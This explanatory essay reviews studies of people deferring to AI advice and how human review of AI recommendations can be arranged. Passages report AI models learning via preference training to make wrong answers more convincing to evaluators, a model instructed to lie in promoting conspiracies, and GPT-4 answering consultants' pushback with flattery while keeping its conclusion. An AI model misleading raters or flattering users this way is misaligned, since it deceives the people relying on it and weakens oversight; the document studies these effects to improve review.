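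### An answer is there for the taking

People can avoid giving a wrong answer by saying "I don't know". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still say it when a model offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives. Participants could always decline to answer. About half had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model. The researchers chose questions that this model got wrong almost every time because such details rarely appear in online text.

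In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no advice and 6% when they had it. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, the share of questions people declined fell from 44% without advice to 3% with it.

Later experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the fourth experiment, in which a reminder of this rule appeared with every question. Responses not counted in the other two columns were wrong answers.

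| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Advice available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No advice, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Advice available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Without payment, access to advice raised the share of wrong answers by 47 points. About 30 of those points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and the other 17 from people who would otherwise have been right, so the advice did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Across all the experiments without payment that scored accuracy, people were right 27.5% of the time on their own and 9.2% with advice. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 with advice.

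Payment helped a little. People consulted the model on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they were right more often. But under this rule, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and most people with advice answered anyway. Going by the averages in the table, people with advice lost 6 cents a question, while those without it lost half a cent. The last experiment displayed the advice automatically, as search engines now do with their summaries, and the results were much the same.

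Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was bad, but participants had little reason to suspect that it was. Three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on five of the six questions, so someone used to a good chatbot could reasonably expect help with film trivia. The experiments show what happens when people receive a wrong answer. The researchers leave open whether "I don't know" answers would drop as much if the advice were usually right.

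### Deferring to advice that people could check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions that are easier to get right by thinking them through. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 together, and the bat costs 1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 0.05, but the answer that comes to mind is 0.10. If the ball cost 0.10, the bat would cost 1.10 and the two together 1.20.

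In three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven such questions, most of them with an optional assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people with an AI assistant opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. People without the assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when the advice on offer was correct and 31.5% when it was faulty. People with the assistant were also more confident overall (77% against 65%), although about half of the advice was wrong.

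Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from deliberately handing a task to a tool such as a calculator. But they count every case in which someone followed a wrong answer as surrender. This overstates how often people surrender, because the wrong answer was the mistake people tend to make unaided. Someone who thought hard, arrived at 0.10 and then saw the assistant agree would count as having surrendered.

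A rough calculation suggests that in most cases where people followed the faulty advice, they would probably have been wrong anyway. Suppose the advice had no effect on questions where people didn't open the chat. For average accuracy to be 31.5%, accuracy on the questions where they did open it must have been about 19%. If these people would otherwise have done as well as the group without an assistant, the faulty advice led to 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations. That is about a third of the roughly 80 consultations in which they followed it.

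Deferring can also be a good policy on average. If the assistant is right a fraction *a* of the time, people with access to it should score

71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*)

which is above 45.8 whenever *a* is more than 36%. Even this assistant, wrong half the time, left people slightly better off. What should worry us is how little the quality of the advice affected whether people took it.

Over the three experiments, people who consulted the assistant and got a faulty answer followed it 73.2% of the time. In 19.7% of cases they overrode it and were right, and in 7.1% they rejected it and still got the question wrong. People who did well on a short reasoning test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking were more likely to reject faulty advice, and those who trusted AI more were less likely to. These links are correlations, so they don't show that teaching people to distrust AI would help, and general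 distrust would also lead them to reject correct advice.

A limit of 30 seconds per question barely changed how often people followed faulty advice (72%, compared with 75% without a limit). But it made rejecting the advice less useful, because people had less time to find the right answer themselves.

Payment combined with feedback made more difference. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Payment alone had only a modest effect on the film questions, which suggests that feedback matters, but the difference may also be because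 people can recheck a sum but not a film they have half forgotten.

### A friendly tone

A conversational tone can make a false answer more believable, even when the claim is absurd. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people each put one prompt to what they believed was a new AI health assistant. The assistant replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The researchers' explanation is that people normally expect a machine to lack human intuition, and a conversational reply weakens that expectation. Buttons for checking the answer lowered trust only among the people who clicked them.

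Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. The chatbot was warm for half the participants and neutral for the other half. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded whether they did. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and some people always checked while others never did. Participants earned 10 pence for each question they answered, so they had little financial reason to check.

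A familiar fact can make a wrong answer more convincing. One of the questions asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths, and the chatbot wrongly answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. A reader who remembers that mosquitoes are the deadliest animals to humans has a reason to agree. But the question is about one individual animal, and the right answer is a tigress from Champawat. A reader who agreed with the chatbot would be making the same mistake that models make on altered problems.

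Friendliness doesn't always have this effect. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that a polite chatbot made people less likely to accept its errors on a difficult quiz. Politeness and warmth may work differently, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with a courteous reply. These experiments varied the chatbot's manner, but presumably all of the chatbots wrote fluent English, so the results don't show how much of people's trust comes from fluency itself. Measuring that would require comparing a fluent wrong answer with the same answer written badly.

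### Borrowed confidence

A model's answer can change both what people believe and how sure they are. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two effects in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, using yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning. People working alone were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time, an overestimate of 4 points. The five models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by between 20 and 60 points. Their stated confidence was very similar, although some models were far more accurate than others.

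In a second experiment, people answered first and then saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, sometimes with the model's stated confidence. They could then revise both their answer and their own confidence. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but confidence rose by more. People's overconfidence grew by 4.2 points if they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw its stated confidence. Seeing the stated confidence made people surer, but not significantly more accurate, than seeing the answer alone.

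The whole effect came from people who had been unsure. Those who started out more confident than the median gained no accuracy and became no more overconfident. When the model's confidence was only 80–90%, its answer didn't improve people's accuracy, but they still became too confident.

Overconfidence can lead to losses when people decide how much to risk. In an invented example, a contract earns a company 1 million if a director's judgement is correct and loses 4 million if it isn't. Signing is profitable on average only if the chance of being correct is above 80%. A director who is right 66% of the time and believes the figure is 70% will decline. After seeing the model's answer and its confidence, the director might be right 72% of the time and believe the figure is 84%. The director would then sign, and the company would lose 0.4 million on average (0.72 × 1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.4).

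The company is worse off even though the director's judgement has improved. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a formal model in which people invest more when they feel more certain. Their figures come from older language models, and a newer one that stated its uncertainty accurately could do less harm.

### Training that rewards approval

Human raters help to train the models that other people later rely on, and the errors raters miss can shape what a model produces. Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that raters approve and *f* the share of wrong answers they approve. The overall approval rate is

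*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*

If half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the overall approval rate is 65%. Raising the share of right answers to 60% would increase the approval rate to 70%. Making the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve half of them, would have the same effect without improving accuracy. If the model is rewarded for approval, both changes earn the same reward, and training will favour whichever is easier to learn.

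In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave evaluators a few minutes to judge models' answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After preference training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the evaluators accepted more of their wrong answers, even though nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The result is limited to models of that period and evaluators with little time. Training with verifiable rewards now avoids the problem for programs that come with tests, but not for advice on judgement tasks.

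People also don't reliably recognize bad arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could shift belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it.

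The researchers told the model to deceive people, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces deception. The results also give some grounds for optimism. An instruction to use only accurate information made the model much less effective at promoting conspiracies, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them, and later corrections undid the damage.

### From quizzes to decisions at work

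Wharton Executive Education (2026) says Shaw and Nave's results have "significant implications for anyone managing people". That may well be true, but managers differ from Shaw and Nave's participants in ways that could make them harder or easier to mislead.

The people who answered the film questions received a base payment of 30 pence for the whole survey. They probably knew little about the details in question, and no colleague or client would ask them to explain an answer. A professional has relevant knowledge and a reputation to lose. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on automated aids when someone held them accountable for accuracy, and their own payments of 10 cents had a similar effect. A director who is personally liable for a loss has a much stronger incentive to be accurate.

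Expertise should also help, but confidence is a poor substitute for it. Seeing a model's answer didn't make the confident participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment more overconfident, but it didn't correct their mistakes either. In the earlier test, people who were 100% sure of an answer were right only 81% of the time.

Feedback is harder to get at work. Shaw and Nave's participants learned within seconds whether they had been right to trust the assistant. The directors considering a new market will get only late and ambiguous results, so they could take a model's advice many times without finding out how often it was wrong.

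Experience may also make managers more likely to accept a wrong answer when it is the usual one. The faulty advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments matched the answer people were already inclined to give. Many managers learned at business school to favor differentiation, so a memo recommending it could seem more convincing to them even if their company sells road salt to buyers who choose the lowest bid. This is an inference from the quizzes, and trials with physicians and consultants offer more direct evidence about professionals.

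Directors who recognize that they know too little about local demand to make a decision usually postpone the vote or ask for more information. If they read a model's memo first, they may vote anyway because it gives them a recommendation to vote on, even though it doesn't supply the missing facts. To test this, researchers could give experienced managers a case with a decisive fact left out, show a model's recommendation to half of them, and count how many in each group ask for the fact before they decide.

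## Which errors can human review catch, and how should it be arranged?

The road-salt company's directors ask a model how to invest their 1.2 million, and it writes a memo recommending the new unloading dock. The finance director has to review the memo before the vote. Whether the finance director catches a mistake depends on what a reviewer would need to notice it.

| What is wrong with the memo | What would reveal it | Example |
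|---|---|---|
| A false or misused source | Opening the source | The councils' specification doesn't say what the memo claims |
| A wrong calculation | Redoing the sum | The dock would pay for itself in two years, not one |
| A fact the model never had | Knowledge of the case | The bank won't extend the company's credit |
| A missing option | A list made without the memo | The company could share a competitor's dock |
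| An assumption the reviewer shares | Someone who doesn't share it | Everyone expects a normal winter |

### Sources and sums

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing every year. False citations should be the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can look up a court case, but presumably nobody opened the sources before filing.

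A real case that doesn't support the point is harder to spot than an invented one, because a reviewer who confirms only that the case exists will miss the error. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer may sound reasonable and cite a real case, but misstate what the case says.

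Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found (R) with the share of flags that are right (P), was only 55.0%. Since

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision must have been about 41%. For every 100 errors, a lawyer would have to check about 207 flags to find the 84 that were real.

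Review can work well when reviewers have something to compare the text with. *For the record*, an article on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer can compare such a note with the recording or with their own memory of the appointment. Sums are just as easy to check, but people often accept a tempting figure without redoing the calculation, as their answers to the bat-and-ball question showed.

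### Professionals given wrong advice

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and all had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. Its first-choice diagnoses were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

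After statistical adjustment, reasoning scores differed by 14 points across all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that the physicians did worse than they would have done alone. Some of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice.

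Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
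|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could see the mammogram, so they had what they needed to disagree. The suggestions were ratings without any explanation, which means people can defer to a machine even when it offers no fluent argument.

Physicians also miss errors in routine correspondence. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts of 18 replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors, of which the physicians missed two-thirds on average. Only one physician dealt with all four. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that physicians sent 35–45% of faulty drafts without any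 edits. Nine in ten physicians had called the drafts trustworthy.

Management consultants face a different difficulty, because they can question the model and it will answer. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that GPT-4 helped consultants at Boston Consulting Group with many tasks but made them less likely to solve a business case chosen to be beyond the model's abilities. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a later study by some of the same researchers, in which 72 of the firm's employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in.

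The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added more figures to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised greater effort, but kept its conclusion. The logs show how GPT-4 argued but don't measure how often the consultants gave in, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a model's defence of its own answer is not an independent check, and Walsh reports that the researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat.

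### Omissions and shared assumptions

A document does not show what it leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, concludes that the only way to find an omission, such as a controlling precedent missing from the draft, is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do.

AI reviewers are bad at finding omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took clinical notes and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering one fact. A model then read the transcript of the appointment and scored both notes. Across eight versions of this test, the model scored the flawed copy below the original 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%.

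It is less clear whether people have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues note that physicians who reviewed draft messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. In other studies they cite, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions, and radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words. Missing words are easier to notice because the sentence often looks wrong without them. People therefore often miss omissions, but it is too early to say that they always miss them more often than other errors.

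The clinicians in these studies also had a source that contained, or at least hinted at, the missing fact, whereas a director reviewing an investment memo has no comparable record of everything the company should consider.

The AI reviewers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. On notes from real products, the first version caught 51.7% but flagged 22.4% of the notes in which a separate panel had found no error. Fox and colleagues didn't test people, but a human reviewer could use the same method by listing what a good memo must cover before reading it.

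A list doesn't protect against an assumption the reviewer shares with the model, because the reviewer will leave the same thing off the list. But people and models make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI systems did better than either alone because their errors differed. A reviewer who has already read the model's answer may judge less independently. The reviewer can also influence the model. Quantified Health's *AI as teammate in medical diagnosis* (2025), a blog post about another trial, notes that the AI's analysis shifted with the clinician's diagnosis when it received that diagnosis first.

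### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also give AI output too little weight. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to assess cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a test result. Some learned that the result came from an AI prediction, and others that it came from an equally accurate dipstick test. The physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI prediction, and about a third largely ignored it.

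Auditors' reactions to AI-assisted advice can depend on how they feel about their own skills. In experiments that the researchers describe for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors received advice from a specialist who relied on AI to a greater or lesser degree but always reached the same conclusion. Auditors who had just written about their weakest professional skills gave less weight to the advice that relied heavily on AI and thought the specialist less competent, but those who had written about their strongest skills did not.

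### What the error rates add up to

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, and a reviewer rejects half of the unsound ones and 5% of the sound ones. The table shows the results if 100 of the recommendations are unsound, and if a better model reduces that number to 10.

| | 100 unsound | 10 unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound and rejected | 50 | 5 |
| Sound but rejected | 45 | 49.5 |
| Unsound but accepted | 50 | 5 |
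| Sound and accepted | 855 | 940.5 |
| Unsound share of accepted recommendations | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| False alarms as a share of rejections | 47% | 91% |

If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are unsound, review cuts the unsound share from 10% to 5.5%. About one in 18 reviewed recommendations is still unsound, so reviewed advice cannot be assumed to be safe.

With only 10 errors, the results are better but the reviewer's job is worse. If each rejection causes an hour of extra work, the company spends about 11 hours for each error caught, compared with about two in the first case. The reviewer keeps hearing that the model was right, and may naturally start reading faster and objecting less.

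Suppose the reviewer now rejects only 20% of the unsound recommendations and 1% of the sound ones. The reviewer would then catch two errors, raise about ten false alarms and accept eight errors instead of five, but the company's records would still show 1,000 completed reviews.

### Do people and models do better together?

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. They found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most promising where people outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content.

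In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found and read the studies, yielding 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
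| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of +0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. An effect of −0.35 means that the average human-AI combination does better than about 36% of results from the human or the AI alone, whichever is stronger.

The second comparison is demanding because it requires knowing which party is stronger, and people often find that out only afterwards. It also rests on just 171 of the comparisons, and results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but caution that the link may not be causal.

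Some human-AI teams outperform both the human and the AI working alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, and GPT-4o with a human partner outperformed GPT-4o alone. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they can't have simply copied its answers. The paper attributes the gains to active questioning and checking.

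### The case against human override

A reviewer who can overrule a model can make decisions worse if the model is the better judge. An essay in the medical journal JAMA made this argument in August 2026. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports the essay's claim that, in some kinds of work, AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians do with or without it.

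The essay, co-written by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, gives two reasons. People, especially highly trained ones, often distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. They may also lose skills they no longer practise. The essay cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

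*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, but most of that advantage disappeared when a physician made the final decision.

The reviewer in the table above shows how this can happen. A decision counts as right if a sound recommendation is accepted or an unsound one is rejected. With 100 unsound recommendations, review raises the number of right decisions from 900 to 905. With 10, it lowers the number from 990 to about 945, although the reviewer is just as good as before.

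But the two kinds of mistake seldom cost the same. Let u be the unsound share, c the share of unsound recommendations the reviewer rejects and f the share of sound ones. If accepting an unsound recommendation costs L and rejecting a sound one costs C, the review is worth having, apart from the reviewer's time, when

u · c · L > (1 − u) · f · C

Review is worthwhile if L is at least 0.9 times C when 100 of 1,000 recommendations are unsound, or at least 9.9 times C when 10 are. It can be worthwhile even when it lowers the number of right decisions, because a bad investment could bankrupt the company, while rejecting a good one costs little if the directors can approve it next month.

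The essay also warrants caution because most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as its authors acknowledge, and two of them have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replies that physicians have to stay involved because health care is about people. His argument is about what patients want and does not settle the question of accuracy.

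Written cases also favour the model, because someone has already collected the relevant facts. In practice, a reviewer may know something that is not in the prompt. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* cites a 2025 paper in The Lancet Digital Health which found that physicians' input improved models' diagnoses in complex cases.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to a reviewer who overrules a good model on a hunch about information the model also had, and much less to one who supplies a missing fact or identifies a false source. A company can account for this difference by requiring reviewers to give a specific reason for each rejection.

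### When to look at the answer, and what to check it with

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should decide before seeing the model's answer, which should protect their independence. In the trial that Quantified Health describes, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own diagnosis first scored 82% and those without AI scored 75%. The AI alone scored 87%, and the differences among the 85%, 82% and 87% scores were not statistically significant. A review of 52 clinical studies, whose summary is reproduced in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found a greater benefit when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together.

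Following the advice early does little harm when it is usually right. Writing down a view before seeing the advice should matter more when the advice is wrong, because the reviewer then has a disagreement to explain. Writing a view first also shows whether the reviewer had enough information to form one.

Verification tools help people who use them. McVerry reports that participants in the Penn State experiment with false health information saw a small warning icon, a button they had to click before continuing, an optional button or nothing. The icon alone was not enough. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it, and trust fell only among those who did.

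People who choose to click may be more sceptical to begin with, so the button may not explain all of the fall in trust. The chatbot's information was always false, so any fall in trust counted as an improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether a button helps people tell good answers from bad ones.

A warning may work better if it identifies which answer needs attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

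The trial didn't separate the effects of the traffic light and the general figure. The researchers had also planted the errors themselves. The other models are more likely to miss an error that ChatGPT makes on its own, since models often share mistakes, so the light might be green despite the error.

Explanations are a less reliable aid. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. But AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians using a biased model were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

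### Keeping reviewers alert

Planted errors can show whether anyone is checking. Suppose a company slips 20 flawed recommendations into a reviewer's work and the reviewer catches 12. The estimated catch rate is 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If the reviewer has also caught 30 real errors, there were probably about 50 in total, of which about 20 got through.

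Planting errors also makes rejecting recommendations more rewarding, because more of the rejections are correct. With 10 real errors in 1,000 recommendations, 91% of rejections were false alarms. Adding 40 planted errors lowers that to about 66%, if the reviewer's error rates stay the same. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove them before anyone acts on them.

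Few studies seem to have directly tested whether planting errors improves people's review of language model output. The closest evidence is a survey of 380 Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026). Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But students who check more will also find more fabrications, so the survey doesn't show that encountering errors makes people more careful.

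Reviewing every recommendation equally can leave too little time for each. A reviewer with 100 hours for 1,000 recommendations has six minutes for each. That is too short for an investment memo but may be enough for a clinical note, which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit in a simulation reported in *For the record*. The reviewer could instead spend 27 minutes on each of the 200 recommendations with the most at stake and 30 minutes on each of 20 others chosen at random.

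*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that people should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. It also warns of approval fatigue, in which people who face too many requests stop reading them. Both points are sensible, but they rest more on companies' experience and reasoning than on trials. An action's stakes are also easier to judge than its uncertainty, because a model can sound sure when it is wrong.

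The random sample matters because a filter can miss errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in the main US food-aid programme, assuming that 80% of the AI's flags are real errors. Even when the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, relying on its flags alone brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate, compared with 27 when the unflagged cases also received ordinary review.

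A reviewer who finds an error must also be able to act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they may overrule the system, train on cases it is known to get wrong, and suffer no career penalty for overruling it. If a manager judges reviewers by how many cases they finish, every rejection counts against them.

The evidence for these rules is limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on oversight consists mostly of artificial checking tasks or general argument, so it provides little evidence about oversight at work. The concern about time pressure has some experimental support, since Shaw and Nave's participants were less able to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one when they had a 30-second limit.

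### Reviewing one investment recommendation

The dock would use up the salt company's whole reserve and would be hard to resell, so the memo deserves a full review. The chair gives the finance director two weeks and the authority to postpone the vote.

Before opening the memo, the finance director writes down a provisional choice, every option worth considering and the facts that would decide between them. One of the listed options, sharing a competitor's dock, is missing from the memo. The director would probably not have noticed the omission just by reading the memo.

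The director then opens the councils' specification to confirm that it contains nothing about corrosion, and redoes the sum showing that the dock would pay for itself in two years. Both checks support the memo. Asking the model whether it is sure would add nothing to them.

Next, the director asks the depot manager, who hasn't read the memo, what could go wrong. The manager remembers a mild winter in which sales fell by half. The director had used the same cost per tonne as the model, and neither analysis included a check on whether it would hold in a bad year.

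Suppose each tonne costs 46, of which 10 goes on wages, rent and other expenses that don't fall with sales. On the usual 200,000 tonnes, those expenses come to 2 million a year. The dock would cut the other 36 a tonne to 33. If the company sells 100,000 tonnes at 50 a tonne, it takes in 5 million.

| | Without the dock | With the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that vary with sales | 3.6 million | 3.3 million |
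| Fixed costs | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |
| Loss in one mild winter | 0.6 million | 0.3 million |
| Loss in two mild winters | 1.2 million | 0.6 million |
| Reserve left to cover it | 1.2 million | 0 |

The dock would halve the loss from mild winters, but paying for it would use up the reserve, which would otherwise just cover two such winters. The company would then need to borrow 0.6 million to cover the remaining loss, and the finance director knows that the bank has refused to extend its credit.

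The director objects that the plan requires a loan the company can't get, which the other directors can check by reading the bank's letter. The director has no special insight into the demand for salt and doesn't dispute the model's assessment of it. The directors postpone the vote and ask the competitor what it would charge to share its dock.
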